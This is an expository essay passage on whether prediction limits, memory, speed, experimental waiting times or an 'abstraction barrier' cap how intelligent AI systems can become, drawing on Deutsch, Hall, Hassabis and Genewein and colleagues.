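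### Forecasts in a chaotic world

In forecasting, the missing ingredient is often information, which no amount of computing can replace. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens after

t = d × log₂(E / e) days

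Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecaster can tolerate an error 64 times as large as the one in today's measurements. The forecast lasts 12 days. Halving the initial error extends it to 14 days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it to 32. If the instruments' errors are random and independent, halving the error by averaging takes four times as many readings, so the 20 extra days would take about a million times as many. Even a perfect model of the atmosphere with unlimited computing power couldn't extend the forecast that far without those readings.

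The computer scientist Neil Lawrence concludes that limits on prediction also limit how intelligent anything can usefully be. Politics provides some support for this. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) repeats a thought experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody in 1900 could have said how.

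The 2016 paper accepts the limit but argues that people may not be close to it. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Both groups faced the same unpredictability, so most participants must have been well short of the limit. The paper also notes that experts do badly in fields where they rarely find out whether they were right, such as intelligence analysis. Some error that looks irreducible may come from a lack of feedback, although a machine would need feedback too.

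An agent also doesn't always have to see far ahead. A pilot can't predict each gust of wind but can land safely by correcting for each one as it comes. A machine that noticed changes sooner and responded faster would often outperform people even if its forecasts were no better than theirs.

### Whether there could be a higher kind of mind

Another proposed limit would allow machines to think faster than people, but not to understand anything people couldn't. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone could explain. A single computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. In his view, a machine could think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with technology.

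J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute considers a version of this idea that doesn't depend on understanding. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, so in one sense that person is as powerful as any AI. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is a similar case, meant to show that someone who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese correctly by following rules, without understanding the answers. Likewise, a person who emulated a superintelligence by hand would not come to understand its ideas by doing so. Speed is the more practical difficulty, as it was for Hassabis's argument about Turing machines. Hall puts the slowdown at about a quadrillion to one.

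Limited memory is also a problem for Deutsch's view. Suppose the shortest explanation of something has a trillion steps. A person reading one step a second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to finish, and by then would have forgotten nearly all of it. A large team could check every step, but no member would understand the whole. Deutsch could reply that good explanations are much shorter than this, as those found so far have been, including Claude's proof about invariant subspaces. But people would naturally have found the short explanations first, and some things worth knowing may not have one.

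Even if Deutsch is right, the room above human level could be enormous. Claude's proof showed that being able to follow an explanation doesn't mean being able to find it, and in practice a difference in speed or memory can matter as much as a difference in kind.

Hall also uses the pencil-and-paper case to show that intelligence has a ceiling for any given amount of computing. If better software could increase intelligence per operation without limit, a person shuffling cards could run a superintelligence in real time, which is plainly impossible. Each computing speed must therefore have a best possible program. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much better that program would be than a human brain.

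### Waiting for experiments

However fast a machine thinks, it still has to wait for physical processes. Genewein and colleagues list chemical reactions, the building of new equipment, and systems such as organisms and economies that are too complicated to simulate precisely. Even in AI research, a machine would have to wait for training runs to finish and factories to make chips.

Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only down to a minimum. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a microbe and each test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or some 42 years. If the researcher can mix compounds without spoiling their effects, each test can rule out half the candidates, so ten tests are enough. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.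 The researcher can even run all ten tests at once by putting each compound in a different combination of mixtures.

That reduces 42 years to a month, and people already know how to do it. A superintelligence might find similar time savings in many places where people haven't looked. But if the microbe takes a month to respond, no plan that relies on the test can finish sooner. Going faster would require finding a quicker sign that a compound works or predicting the result from what people already know.

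### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues also leave open the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", which would limit present AI in particular. Under this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that computation alone can't produce such concepts, because only an experiencing agent can connect symbols with physical reality.

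They ask what a modern language model could do if its training text were just as long but contained only the science of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity to start from. This seems right, but it would also be true of a person. People took centuries to get from Newton's predecessors to Einstein, even with telescopes and laboratories. A fairer comparison would let the model run experiments and give it as much working time as all those scientists had.

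Hassabis has suggested a better test, which is whether an AI could find general relativity with only the information Einstein had. One person did most of that work, so a machine could pass without matching a whole civilisation. He said in 2025 that the systems of the time clearly couldn't pass.

The research results of 2026, such as the proofs about invariant subspaces and the Navier–Stokes equations, rule out the crudest version of the hypothesis, that AI can only repeat what people already know. They count less against Lerchner's version, because people had posed all of these problems in terms that people had invented. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas and creating a new field. They place AI's achievements so far, including automated proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two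 groups.

An old question can require a new concept. A proof may define an object that nobody had thought of, and that object may be more useful than the theorem. We therefore can't tell from the wording of a conjecture whether its proof used only ideas people already had. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, so a machine doesn't always need human examples to find useful patterns. However, AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear result after every game, and a scientist facing an unexplained observation has neither.

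The hypothesis is hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance what would count as a new concept. Almost any idea can look like a recombination of earlier ones in hindsight. Even calculus built on earlier work on areas and tangents. The most convincing evidence against the barrier would be a concept that an AI introduced and researchers then found useful on problems the AI had never worked on.
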